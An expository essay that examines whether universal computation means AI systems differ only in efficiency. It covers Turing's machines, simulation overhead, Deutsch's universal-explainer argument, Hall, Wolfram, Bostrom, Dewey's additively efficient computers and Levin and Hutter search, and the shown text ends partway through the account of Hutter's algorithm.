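# Universal computation and whether AI systems differ only in efficiency

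## Universal computers, simulation and what counts as a capability

A universal computer can compute whatever any other computer can, given a suitable program and enough time and memory. Laptops, phones and the servers that run AI systems would all be universal in this sense if they got more memory whenever they ran short. The idea dates from 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer, and it has since become a premise in arguments about artificial intelligence. The 1936 result gives fairly good support to the claim that any universal computer can do the work of any other, but it hardly supports two conclusions drawn from that claim. The first is that two AI systems can differ only in how efficiently they reach an answer. The second, which some writers add, is that this difference will matter less and less as hardware gets faster, so that rival designs end up able to do much the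 same things.

### Turing's machines

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1936) wanted to define exactly what it means to calculate by rule. He described a machine modelled on a person calculating on squared paper. In place of the paper, the machine has a long tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and it reads one square at a time. It has a fixed, finite number of internal states, which correspond to the person's states of mind. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules specifies what to print or erase, whether to move one square left or right or stay put, and which state comes next.

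One of Turing's example machines uses four states to print 0 1 0 1 0 1 forever. In the first state it prints a 0 and moves right. In the second it moves right without printing, which skips a square, because Turing usually left alternate squares free for rough notes. In the third it prints a 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it skips another square and returns to the first state. Longer tables of such instructions can produce the digits of π or list every provable formula of a system of logic.

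A table of rules is text, so another machine can take it as input. The universal machine depends on this. Turing wrote his tables in a standard code of seven characters, then replaced each character with a digit, so that each machine became a single whole number. The number for the 0 1 0 1 machine has 47 digits.

The universal machine's tape begins with the coded rules of another machine, M. After the rules, the universal machine keeps a record of M's situation: everything on M's tape, the square M is reading, and M's current state. To work out M's next move, it marks the state and symbol in the latest record, then compares them with each rule in turn, letter by letter, until it finds the rule that matches. If that rule calls for a new digit, the universal machine prints it. It then writes a new record of M's situation after the move and repeats the process. The universal machine is simulating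 M, which means it reproduces M's outputs by following a description of M.

The universal machine's own table stays the same. To make the machine behave differently, someone changes the program, which is the text at the start of the tape. Gonda, Reinhart and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Universality in Physics, Computer Science, and Beyond*, describe this as trading mechanical engineering for software engineering. People can write new programs instead of building new machines.

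Universal machines also share limits. In the same paper, Turing proved that no machine can determine from a machine's description, in every case, whether that machine will keep printing digits forever. Since universal computers can all simulate one another, if one of them cannot solve a problem even with unlimited time, none of the others can either.

### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

It is a theorem that one Turing machine can simulate all the others. The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is the further claim that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation a person could do by rote. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, spells out the strict meaning of "by rote" here. The method must consist of a finite number of exact instructions, produce its result in a finite number of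 steps if carried out without error, be something a person could in principle do with only paper and pencil, and require no insight or ingenuity.

Nobody has proved the thesis to general satisfaction, because half of it is an informal idea about what people can do, but the evidence for it is good. Turing argued that a person can take in only so many squares at a glance and has only so many distinguishable states of mind, so a machine can do in a few steps whatever the person does in one. The agreement between different definitions of computability is further evidence. Several mathematicians of the period defined it in ways that look nothing like tapes and squares, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* records that all these definitions pick out exactly the same calculations.

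The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a person can calculate by rote. Whether a Turing machine can match every possible physical device is a separate question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The distinction hardly matters for today's AI programs, which already run on digital computers and so could run on any other universal computer with enough memory. But anyone who wants to extend this claim to human minds, as the physicist David Deutsch does, needs a separate argument that a computer can simulate a brain, because the case Church and Turing made for their thesis doesn't supply one.

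### Overhead

To simulate one move of a machine M, the universal machine takes many steps, because it has to go back to M's rules and then compare, mark and copy symbols. Overhead is the extra time or memory that simulation requires compared with running the original machine. It comes in three forms, which behave very differently as runs get longer. Suppose the original machine takes *t* steps.

A fixed overhead is a set number of steps added once, such as those needed to translate a program before it starts. If the overhead is a million steps, a run of *t* steps becomes *t* + 1,000,000. A run of a million steps doubles in length, while a run of a trillion steps grows by one part in a million.

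A constant-factor overhead slows every run by the same ratio. If imitating each original step takes a hundred steps, simulating a run of *t* steps takes 100 × *t* steps, so a million-step run and a trillion-step run are both slowed a hundredfold.

The third form is an overhead that grows with the length of the run. If simulating *t* steps takes *t* × *t* steps, a run of a million steps takes a million times as many, and a run of a trillion takes a trillion times as many. Turing's 1936 design has a growing overhead because it keeps every old record on the tape. It has to travel between the rules at one end and the latest record at the other, and that distance increases as the simulation runs.

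The original Church–Turing thesis puts no limit on how long a simulation takes, but a later strengthening, the extended Church–Turing thesis, does. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the computer scientist Andrew Yao, if some hardware device computes a function in time *T*, then a Turing machine can compute it in time *T* to the power *k*, where *k* is a fixed number that depends on the problem. Computer scientists call this kind of increase polynomial. They contrast it with exponential growth, where the size of the problem, *n*, appears in the exponent, as in 2 to the power *n*. For *n* = 100, *n* squared is 10,000 and 2 to the power *n* has 31 digits. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that theorists care much more about this distinction than about finer ones because details such as whether a machine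 has one tape or two can change the exact running time but almost never move a problem from one category to the other.

Yao concluded that, if the extended thesis is true, anyone who wants more efficient computers need only, at least in principle, improve the technology behind the present designs.

Quantum computers are the reason to doubt the extended thesis. They store and process information in quantum states, and they can use Shor's algorithm to break a large number into its prime factors in polynomial time. Nobody knows how to do that on an ordinary computer. The fastest known method takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the number's length, and much internet encryption relies on factoring staying hard. If no fast ordinary method exists, and if physics lets people build quantum computers at scale, the extended thesis is false. But nobody has proved that a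 fast ordinary method is impossible, so the thesis has not been refuted. The original thesis is unaffected, since an ordinary computer can factor any number by trying one divisor after another for long enough.

Even if the extended thesis were true, a polynomial slowdown could still be too large to be practical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that a running time of *n* to the power 1,000 would count as polynomial, though no one could wait for it. Much smaller powers can also be impractical. With *k* = 3, the known bound for a Turing machine simulating an idealised version of an ordinary computer, a run of a million steps could grow to a million trillion. A processor that performs three billion steps a second would finish the original run in a third of a millisecond, but would need more than ten years for the longer one.

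### Repertoire and capability

What a system "can do" may refer to its repertoire or its capability. Its repertoire is everything it could do with unlimited time and memory. Its capability is what it can do within stated limits on time, memory, money and data. Efficiency links the two, and is how little of a specified resource a system uses to reach a given result. Universal computers have the same repertoire by definition, but they can differ in everything else.

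*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a human clerk who follows a book of rules exactly and has an unlimited supply of paper. If a modern chess program were printed as such a book, each instruction would be trivial, such as adding two numbers, comparing the result with another number, or turning to a given page. A clerk who had never played chess could in principle carry out every step and arrive at the same move as the program, without learning how a knight moves.

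The clerk would be far too slow. In a sample dialogue, Turing has a respondent take about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers. Lu (2017), in *AI, Native Supercomputing and the Revival of Moore's Law*, gives 3 GHz, or three billion ticks a second, as a typical processor speed by 2005. If one tick counts as one pencil-and-paper operation, which if anything favours the clerk, then one second of the program's computation would take the clerk 90 billion seconds at Turing's pace, or about 2,850 years without sleep. Even at one operation a second, the clerk would need 95 years.

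The amount of paper needed is also a problem. At Turing's estimate of 50 lines to a sheet and 30 digits to a line, one gigabyte of memory would fill about 1.6 million sheets.

The clerk and the chess program have the same chess repertoire, but in a timed game the program plays very strong chess and the clerk never makes a move. Both "can" play the program's chess in the repertoire sense, but choosing which to enter in a tournament is a question about capability. Even careful writers switch between the two senses. In *Quantum computing*, the physicist Andrew Steane (1997) says that quantum computers compute a small class of functions more efficiently, and in the next sentence that some important tasks are therefore "impossible" for any other device. If factoring is one of those tasks, it is in every laptop's repertoire, so he must mean that no realistic budget would allow an ordinary computer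 to finish it.

Turing himself distinguished what a universal computer can do in principle from what it can do with limited speed and storage. His 1950 statement of universality begins with a qualification that people often omit: "considerations of speed apart, it is unnecessary to design various new machines". A few lines earlier, he requires the simulating computer to be fast enough and have an adequate store. When he restates his main question, whether a digital computer could pass for a human being in a typed conversation, he assumes a computer with more storage, more speed and "an appropriate programme". Universality guarantees none of the three. As Lu observes, Turing never specified how fast the machine would have to be, but speed clearly matters in his game. Turing remarks that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic.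 When Turing forecasts how computers will perform in the game in about fifty years, he specifies a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits and five minutes of questioning.

The argument about AI systems treats three claims as one, though each needs separate support. One is that the systems can all perform the same computations. For programs on digital computers with unlimited memory, this is about as well established as anything in computer science.

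Two systems that can compute the same things may still differ in efficiency, and faster computers don't necessarily narrow that gap. The effect depends on the overhead of simulating one system on the other. A fixed overhead becomes insignificant over long runs, a constant-factor slowdown stays the same in proportion, and a growing overhead gets worse. The weaker system also can't simulate the stronger one without a description of its program, however fast it runs.

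The last claim is that capabilities converge in practice, meaning that different designs do about the same things on the budgets people really have. A shared repertoire can't establish this, because it doesn't determine what each design can do within a given budget. A shrinking gap wouldn't establish it either without a further premise about the tasks, such as that being a little slower or less accurate rarely changes who succeeds. Capabilities might also converge for reasons unrelated to simulation, such as developers copying one another's methods. The conclusion would then be true, but the argument from universality wouldn't have shown it.

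## The view that general minds differ only in speed and memory

David Deutsch, the British physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, has made the best-known case that all general minds can have the same ideas. By a general mind he means a person or an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is a machine capable of every kind of thinking that people do. One such mind may be faster than another or remember more, but in his view each can in principle have any idea the other can. If he is right, the gap between a machine and people will never be like the gap between people and ants.

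Deutsch grants that capabilities differ. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, and many cases of it would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. He counts this as a limit on speed. He thinks people only understand universality once they separate limits on time and memory from limits on what a machine can compute at all.

### Deutsch's argument

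Deutsch made the argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and went through it again with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A brain is a physical object. It works by neurons passing electrical signals and by chemicals whose concentrations change.
2. A universal computer can simulate any physical process as closely as anyone likes, given enough time and memory.
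3. A universal computer could therefore run a program that does whatever a brain does. The same goes for the mind of an alien or an AGI.
4. Human brains are universal computers too. Apart from limits on speed and memory, they can run any program.
5. People can add speed and memory. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
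6. People are universal explainers, Deutsch's term for minds that can create and understand any explanation that can be understood at all. An AGI would be one as well.
7. So people and AGIs can understand the same things. They differ only in speed and memory, and either can get more of both.

The claim that computers can simulate any physical process goes well beyond the Church–Turing thesis, which covers only calculation by rote. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch describes this universality as a deep property of the laws of physics. He concludes that AGI must be possible, even though he thinks the field had made no progress in six decades.

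Deutsch also says he has proved this idea. A LessWrong post, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, quotes him as writing that it remained a guess until the 1980s, when he proved it with the quantum theory of computation. He was more careful in *The Deutsch Files III*, a 2024 interview with Naval, saying he had proved that *if* quantum theory is true, then Turing's conjecture is true in physics. The condition matters because Deutsch told Patel that quantum theory is false and that nobody can be sure what its successor will contain. This probably makes little difference for brains, since any successor will have to match quantum theory's predictions about ordinary things like neurons.

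Deutsch also credits Turing with concluding that a program could have all the distinctive attributes of a human brain, including feelings and free will. *Why no AGI?* (Conscious Entities, 2015) objects that this goes far beyond Turing's rather cautious published claims. The objection seems historically fair, but it doesn't affect Deutsch's argument from physics.

Some people think minds might need special hardware, and that an AGI could never love, for example, because love depends on a particular part of the brain. Deutsch replies that such a part can only be a computer, connected to the rest of the brain through the same signals and chemicals as every other part. If somebody were born without it, an artificial device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job, and the person could then feel love. This is a good reply for anyone who accepts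 that physics is computable, and it applies equally well to a supposed organ of mathematical insight.

### From running programs to understanding

A laptop is a universal computer, but it understands nothing. A person with enough paper could carry out every step of an alien's thinking about physics without understanding the alien's theory, just as the clerk produces a chess program's moves without learning chess. Steps 1 to 5 therefore don't establish that people are universal explainers. Deutsch knows this, and told Patel that his argument has one half about hardware and another about software.

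Deutsch's defence of the software half begins with how people arrive at ideas. According to the editor's introduction to his *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in treating scientific theories as bold conjectures, which evidence can test but never supply. In his conversation with Naval, Deutsch contrasts this with biological evolution. Evolution moves by small mutations, and every intermediate creature has to survive, so it could never produce a system for deflecting asteroids, which arrive once in millions of years. An aircraft engineer can propose a completely different tailplane in one sentence, or wings made of paper, and reject the bad idea without building anything. Deutsch says this ability to "get to any idea" is what being universal really means.

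The contrast shows that explanation reaches much further than evolution does, but not that it reaches everything. For the stronger claim, Deutsch relies on the lack of a good account of where explanation would stop. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may lie beyond human brains, as quantum theory lies beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers in his book that if people lack only speed and memory, computers will supply them, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. If people lack something that no added hardware could supply, he argues, part of the world is inexplicable, and he regards that conclusion as no better than belief in the supernatural.

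The second half of this answer is weaker than the first. Rees could say, without invoking anything supernatural, that everything has an explanation but some explanations need a kind of mind people don't have. Deutsch's response is that chimpanzees don't explain anything, so their failure to understand quantum theory is no model for a limit on beings who do explain things. He also puts the burden of proof on the other side. He told Patel that mathematicians can say why certain propositions are undecidable, whereas people who suspect a limit on human understanding usually have no such account. That is a reasonable demand of someone who claims to know there is a limit, but it is less effective against someone who only thinks there might be one.

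Patel pressed Deutsch on differences between people. He cited a survey in which between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans were at the lowest level of literacy, unable to find the expiry date on a driver's licence, and asked whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that brain damage can make a task impossible, but that a group this large must differ in software, by which he means what people have learned and what they want. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. When his own relatives had to emigrate, they learned languages they had never wished to speak.

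Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch thought the cause might be some unmeasured trait that affects how parents treat a child. He may be right, but on this account a lifetime of failing to understand something can never count as evidence against a shared repertoire.

Deutsch guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human mind, although he thinks making them would be highly immoral. If an ape's brain is good enough hardware, then the ability to explain must lie in the program. The claim that general minds share the same repertoire therefore depends on a claim about software, and Deutsch says there is no theory of that software yet. He told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without one.

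### Why he doesn't count chatbots as partial minds

Deutsch does not think today's AI systems are slower or smaller versions of human minds. In his talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI and that AI, considered as a program, is the opposite of AGI.

Deutsch's reason is that universality doesn't come in degrees. *The Beginning of Infinity* describes "jumps to universality", in which a system's range goes from limited to unlimited in a single step. Imitation does come in degrees, so a chatbot can get steadily better at sounding like a person without getting any closer to being one. Deutsch concedes that there could be levels of universality between a machine that really thinks and a universal explainer, but he tentatively assumes there are none because he knows of no plausible argument for them.

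Deutsch applies the same standard to animals. Patel described a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle, which looks like a small conjecture followed by a test. Deutsch attributes the behaviour to an extremely sophisticated genetic program that produces suitable behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings, and says another cat in the same circumstances would do the same thing. He thinks telling a story round a campfire takes far less sophisticated programming, but that no animal can do it.

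When Patel asked about a neural network that learned to make a trillion dollars on the stock market, Deutsch credited whoever had the idea of searching for trades that way. Patel pointed out that game-playing programs such as AlphaZero start almost blank and work out strategy by themselves. Deutsch accepted this for chess but not for the economy, where most value comes from new knowledge. His example was the idea that a smartphone would be good to have, which came when most people thought it wouldn't work. He said, "An AGI could have that idea, but no AI could."

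Deutsch has kept to this position as chatbots have improved. In September 2025, in Sana's podcast episode *David Deutsch*, he still distinguished genuine understanding from pattern matching. *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, in The Decoder, reports his view that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, while a chatbot turns a prompt into output. A follower's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, compares the hope that minds will emerge from larger language models to the old belief in spontaneous generation. On this account, larger models recognise patterns better but don't acquire "explanatory universality".

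None of these restatements identifies a mechanism that would stop a large enough network from learning to explain, and it is hard to see how anyone could identify one without a theory of how people explain things. Deutsch has, however, accepted a test proposed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to The Decoder, Deutsch agreed that it would be convincing evidence of general intelligence if a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and explained why it chose that problem and how it arrived at the solution. A system that solved hard problems chosen by its users would not meet this condition.

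Deutsch's argument gives little support to the claim that two present-day AI systems differ only in efficiency. In his view, people and AGIs can understand the same things, but chatbots are neither people nor AGIs.

### Hall's threshold

In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) asked whether there is a level of ability above which a learner can go on improving itself without limit. He called this level "universality", by analogy with universal computers. Human-level ability may not be enough to reach it, because people might build a machine only as clever as themselves, and that machine might build another that is no cleverer.

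Many AI researchers at the time called unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy", because they had seen decades of learning programs start well and then stall. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko came closest to success, but they stalled too. Hall answers that by the same logic evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, since it also searches for improvements and builds on what it finds. It didn't, so he concludes that some technique must exist that keeps the search manageable as complexity grows. He makes a similar point about reproduction. No factory can make a copy of itself, and somebody who had seen only factories might call self-copying machines impossible, but living cells copy themselves.

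Another objection concerns inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some hypotheses over others. Nothing can learn from limited data without such a bias, and a stronger bias makes learning faster but narrower. This seems to imply that any usable learner must be limited. Hall responds by citing Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which provably finds any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can run the method exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to better and better approximations. He doesn't work out how much computing power those approximations would need, though the question of capability depends mostly on that.

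The evidence from animals is harder to interpret. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but reach a limit, and sceptics suspect that people have a higher one. Hall contrasts our technological progress with that of Neanderthals, whose brains were about 10 per cent larger than ours but whose technology, on the evidence he cites, stayed much the same for 100,000 years. He thinks a gap that wide must come from a difference in kind, such as people having a general learning ability with no limit. But a general learning ability with a very distant limit would explain the gap just as well.

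Hall considers the scientific community the most convincing evidence for the universality hypothesis. Individual scientists forget, grow old and get stuck on a favourite theory. Together, though, scientists have passed one apparent limit after another and learned to override human intuitions about things like solid ground. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. Hall therefore concludes that the hypothesis is true. The scientific record is impressive, but it can only show that science hasn't reached a limit so far.

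He is much less sure about individuals. He suggests that the average person may fall just below the threshold, and guesses from IQ figures that about one person in a hundred is above it. He also mentions the common belief that Newton, Einstein and a few others had insights most people would never reach, however much time they had. Deutsch would reject that, because he thinks every healthy person is already a universal explainer.

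Hall still ends close to Deutsch. He writes that if human intelligence is universal, machines may be faster and have more memory, but they will differ from us "quantitatively and not qualitatively". He expects the same software to run a thousand times faster within ten years, so he doesn't think the speed difference is small. Because his best example of universality is a community, he has mostly defended the claim that humanity could come to understand whatever machines discover, leaving open whether any one person could.

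### Wolfram's equivalence

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the creator of Mathematica, starts from computation in nature. *A New Kind of Science* (2002) proposes his principle of computational equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. Wolfram claims that there is essentially one highest level of computational sophistication, and that most complicated systems are already at it. His evidence is that universality keeps turning up in systems with very different structures, including cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple local rules. He acknowledges that the principle goes further than this evidence.

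If it is true, many natural processes that nobody would call minds are as computationally sophisticated as a brain, so being a universal computer is not special. Universality can't explain why people can do physics, because so much of the natural world shares it.

Wolfram himself doesn't infer that minds differ only in speed and memory. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), he says there wouldn't be much to discuss if the question were about computation in general, but brains do something more limited. They reduce a great deal of sensory data to a few decisions. The world they do this in is full of what he calls computational irreducibility, meaning that the only general way to find out what a system will do is to run it step by step. Brains cope by finding "pockets of reducibility", regularities that let them jump ahead to an answer. Examples include scientific laws and useful concepts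 such as "rock".

Bigger brains could hold more such regularities in mind. Wolfram notes that human languages typically have about 30,000 common words, and wonders whether a larger brain would have millions. It might also follow sentences with much deeper nesting and make analogies between fields that no single person has time to learn. He says people have already met one limit with quadcopters, which human pilots never managed to fly until digital controllers took over most of the work. He thinks there might be all sorts of abstractions that people are basically blind to, and compares our position to that of a dog listening to a conversation about philosophy and catching the occasional "sit".

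That is close to what Rees suggested and Deutsch denies. But Wolfram also partly supports Deutsch. He finds that most higher abstractions don't feel different in structure once he understands them. Some programming ideas that seemed baffling forty years ago now require only education to understand. People can also use computers to run what they can't run in their heads, although they will again take from the results only the regularities a brain can grasp. He expects that a bigger brain could give us at least a rough explanation of its thinking, simplified as if for a five-year-old.

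### Bostrom's direct and indirect reach

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides minds greater than ours into three kinds. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it's no faster than they are. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thinks the three differ in direct reach, meaning that each is especially good at different tasks, but have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually bring about the others.

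Saying that two minds share the same indirect reach is a weaker claim than saying they share the same repertoire in Deutsch's sense. Suppose a very fast mind of ordinary human quality spends a subjective million years on research and builds a machine that can do things the mind can't. The machine's achievements are then within the mind's indirect reach, although the mind may never understand them, much as parents may never understand the work of a child who becomes a mathematician.

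Bostrom's scheme also shows why differences in quality are awkward to reduce to speed. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a person who ran ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet about ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would be only somewhat quicker than one. It isn't clear what it would mean for someone to be ten times better in quality. A person with enough paper could in principle carry out a quality superintelligence's program, so in repertoire the superintelligence is only a very fast simulator, but Bostrom defines quality by what people can't do in practice. His claim about indirect reach also sets no time limit, and he expects digital minds to have components ten million times faster than neurons.

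### Finite memory

A universal computer needs as much memory as its program requires. Human brains, laptops and data centres all have finite memory, so strictly speaking none of them is universal. The objection therefore doesn't distinguish people from machines, but it does count against the claim that a human brain on its own can run any program.

The usual reply is that memory can be outside the head. Turing gave his human clerk an unlimited supply of paper, and Deutsch likes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. This reply works for calculation, because a person with paper can carry out a computation far too long to remember, for as long as the paper lasts.

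Paper helps less with understanding. Wolfram estimates that human working memory, which people can read and change while they think, holds perhaps five to seven items. Someone can use paper to check a thousand-line proof one line at a time and may become certain that every line follows, yet still have no idea why the theorem is true. Good notation helps by packing many items into one, but whether it can always help enough is the same open question as whether people are universal explainers.

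Deutsch's stronger reply is that people could add memory to the brain. Patel doubted that this would be easy, and nobody has yet extended a brain's working memory with hardware. Even if somebody does, it would only mean that a future person with enough additions could understand what an AGI does, not that the AGI could explain it to anyone alive today. The additions would also cost money. Deutsch told Naval that when an AGI copies itself within one computer, each copy has half the memory and half the processing time unless somebody pays for another machine.

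### Human error

People also make mistakes when they follow instructions. If the chance of a slip at each step is *p*, and slips are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps without one is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. A careful clerk who slips on average once in a thousand steps has a 37 per cent chance of completing a thousand steps correctly, and less than a one in 20,000 chance of completing ten thousand. Over three billion steps, which a processor completes in a second, he would make around three million mistakes, any of which could ruin the result.

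The reply is that people can correct errors. If the clerk does each step three times and keeps the majority answer, the result is wrong only when at least two of the tries are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. That still leaves about 9,000 wrong steps in three billion. With nine tries per step, the chance of any wrong step in the whole run drops below one in 2,000.

This takes nine times the work, which turns the clerk's 95 years at one operation a second into about 855. Longer runs need more tries, but the number rises slowly, roughly in line with the number of digits in *n*. So human error slows a simulation that was already hopeless in practice, but it doesn't remove anything from the repertoire.

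The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the clerk never slips when he compares his answers. If he has misunderstood a rule, he will make the same mistake all nine times, and only somebody else can catch it. The problem is worse when people look for explanations, because there is no rule book to check against. Hall worries that a single mind, even with unlimited time and perfect memory, might settle on a mistaken view and never give it up. His remedy is a community whose members start with different biases, so that somebody is likely to be looking in the right place. He gives the example of Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field.

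## The view that different designs converge as computing grows

Deutsch and Hall both accept that two minds able to understand the same things may still differ greatly in speed. Other writers give two separate arguments that such differences matter less and less as computing grows. The simulation argument is that a weaker machine can simulate a stronger one, with an overhead that eventually becomes negligible. The learning argument is that general learning methods beat hand-built designs once computing is plentiful, so everyone ends up with much the same methods.

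### Building the rival

The central idea of the simulation argument comes from Deutsch, although he wasn't writing about AI. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), he proposes rewriting physics in terms of which changes are possible. A constructor is anything that can cause a physical change and remain able to cause it again, roughly as a catalyst does. A universal constructor would be a programmable machine that can do whatever any other programmable constructor can.

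Deutsch starts from a weakness of ordinary universal computers. To imitate another computer, they must simulate it again for every input, which may increase the time and memory needed by a polynomial each time. No computer architecture is best for every task, so he argues that no computer would be universal if the definition of universality included limits on time and memory.

A universal constructor avoids this problem by building a copy of the rival and passing all later inputs to the copy. Each task then takes about as much time and material as it would take the rival. The overhead is the time and material needed to build the copy, which don't depend on how many inputs follow or what they are.

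Suppose the rival solves a problem in one second, the simulator takes 100 seconds to do the same, and the constructor takes a year to build a copy of the rival. Ten million problems then take the rival less than four months, the constructor about 16 months and the simulator almost 32 years. The year of building falls to one per cent of the rival's running time only after the copy has run for a century, so whether it is negligible depends on how long anyone will use the copy.

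Nobody has proved that a universal constructor can exist. Deutsch's argument for it starts with robots that have human-like hands. Engineers could presumably turn any building instructions into a program for these robots, which could then make whatever people can make. If a possible task is beyond people, other beings could presumably work out how to do it and build their own robots. Both sets of robots, combined with a device that sends each job to the right set, could do everything that either set can do. Deutsch finds it implausible that the laws of nature forbid this, and conjectures that a proof is possible.

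*Origins of Life* (2017) still called the question open. In *Tests of constructor theory*, Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026) write that they "expect that a proof exists". They also emphasise how different the machine would be from a computer, since the user would supply only a program and the machine would have to find its own power and raw materials and maintain itself.

As with simulation, that program would have to contain the rival's design, so the argument offers nothing to people who don't have it.

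### Dewey's theorem

Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned Deutsch's idea into a theorem. Dewey (2014), in *Additively efficient universal computers*, writes U(*i*, *x*) for the result when computer *i* runs on input *x*, and T(*i*, *x*) for the amount of some resource, such as time, that the run uses. A computer *u* is an additively efficient universal computer if, for every other computer *i*, there is a program *p* and a fixed number *c* such that for every input *x*:

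U(*u*, *px*) = U(*i*, *x*) and T(*u*, *px*) ≤ T(*i*, *x*) + *c*

Here *px* means the program followed by the input. In words, *u* gives the same answers as *i* and never uses more than *c* extra units of the resource. If *i* never finishes on some input, neither does *u*. The number *c* can differ for each rival and can be enormous, but it can't depend on the input.

Dewey shows that two conditions are enough to guarantee that such computers exist. The first is that the resource is subadditive, which means that a whole run never uses more of it than its parts use in total. Time, memory and energy meet this condition, but a measure that counts each additional unit for more than the last does not. The second is universal construction, which means that some computer *u* can follow a program to build any other computer *i* and hand it the input, using an amount of the resource that doesn't depend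 on the input. Some resource measures break this condition. If the measure is space multiplied by time, for example, a longer input increases the total because it takes up space during construction.

The proof divides *u*'s run at the moment when the new computer is ready with its input loaded. The part before that moment takes at most *c*, by the construction condition, and the part after it is *i*'s ordinary run, which takes T(*i*, *x*). By subadditivity, the whole run takes at most *c* + T(*i*, *x*). It follows that any two additively efficient computers can simulate each other with a fixed overhead.

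Dewey also gives a working example in which the "computers" are programs on the tape of a single Turing machine. He took a small universal machine designed by Marvin Minsky, with four symbols and seven states, and added one symbol and 21 states. On the enlarged machine, the five-character program y1yA0 reads a coded description of any other program and writes that program further along the tape. It then erases itself and the description, and leaves the machine at the start of the new program. The input is stored beyond the new program, so it can be any length without slowing the construction.

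Data centres already do something similar. If two AI programs can run on the same hardware, "constructing" the better one just means loading it, which adds a small, fixed amount of computation. But the better program then replaces the weaker one, so this doesn't show whether the weaker design could have done the same work.

For physical machines, Dewey offers only plausibility arguments. He limits the claim to computers that humanity could ever build, and imagines a general-purpose factory working at the scale of molecules. He thinks that if this factory were at least as capable as a ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, it could eventually build anything people could. His caveat about present-day computers matters more than the theorem for a dispute about current AI systems. He says that none of these computers is flexible enough to be additively efficient, and that computers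 will keep differing in efficiency by up to a polynomial for the near future.

### Searching for a better program

People who don't have a rival's design could try to find an equally good program by search. Leonid Levin devised a universal search in the 1970s for problems whose answers are easy to check. Factoring is one of these, because anybody can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them. As Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes it, the search works like this:

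1. Run all possible programs, written in binary, in parallel.
2. Give a program that is *l* bits long a share of 1/2^*l* of the computing time, so that short programs get the most.
3. Check every answer that a program produces.
4. Stop at the first correct one.

If some program of length *l* can find and check an answer in *t* steps, Levin's search needs at most 2^*l* × *t* steps. The factor 2^*l* depends on the program's length, not on the size of the problem, so Levin's search is slower than the fastest such program by at most a constant factor.

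The factor is 1,024 for a 10-bit program and about 10^301 for a 1,000-bit program, which is only as long as 125 typed characters. Even if the ideal program needed a single step, a computer performing a billion billion steps a second could take 10^283 seconds, compared with the universe's age of about 4 × 10^17 seconds.

Faster hardware helps the search very slowly, because each doubling of speed only lets it cover programs one bit longer in the same time. If speeds doubled every two years, it would take 2,000 years for the search to run as fast as the 1,000-bit program could run today. The program would also run faster on the new hardware, so it would still be 10^301 times faster than the search.

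Marcus Hutter, then at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, found a way to remove most of this factor by searching through proofs. The user supplies a correct program that may be very slow, or a formal specification of the problem. Three processes then run side by side:

- Process A gets 10 per cent of the computing. It lists all proofs in a formal system of logic, in order of length. Whenever a proof establishes that some program always gives the same results as the original, and always finishes within a certain time bound, A adds the program and its bound to a list.
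- Process B gets another 10 per cent. It calculates the listed time bounds for the current input and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
- Process C gets the remaining 80 per cent. It runs the current favourite for one step, then starts again with the latest favourite for two steps, then four, then eight. When a program finishes, C prints the answer and everything stops.

For any program *p* that meets the conditions, the total time on input *x* is at most

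5 × *t*ₚ(*x*) + *d*ₚ × (the time needed to calculate *t*ₚ(*x*)) + *c*ₚ

where *t*ₚ(*x*) is the proven limit on *p*'s running time, and *d*ₚ and *c*ₚ are numbers that depend on *p* but not on the input. The 5 has two causes. C's restarts can make it take up to four times as many steps as the time bound, and C has only 80 per cent of the machine, so the factor is 4 divided by 0.8.

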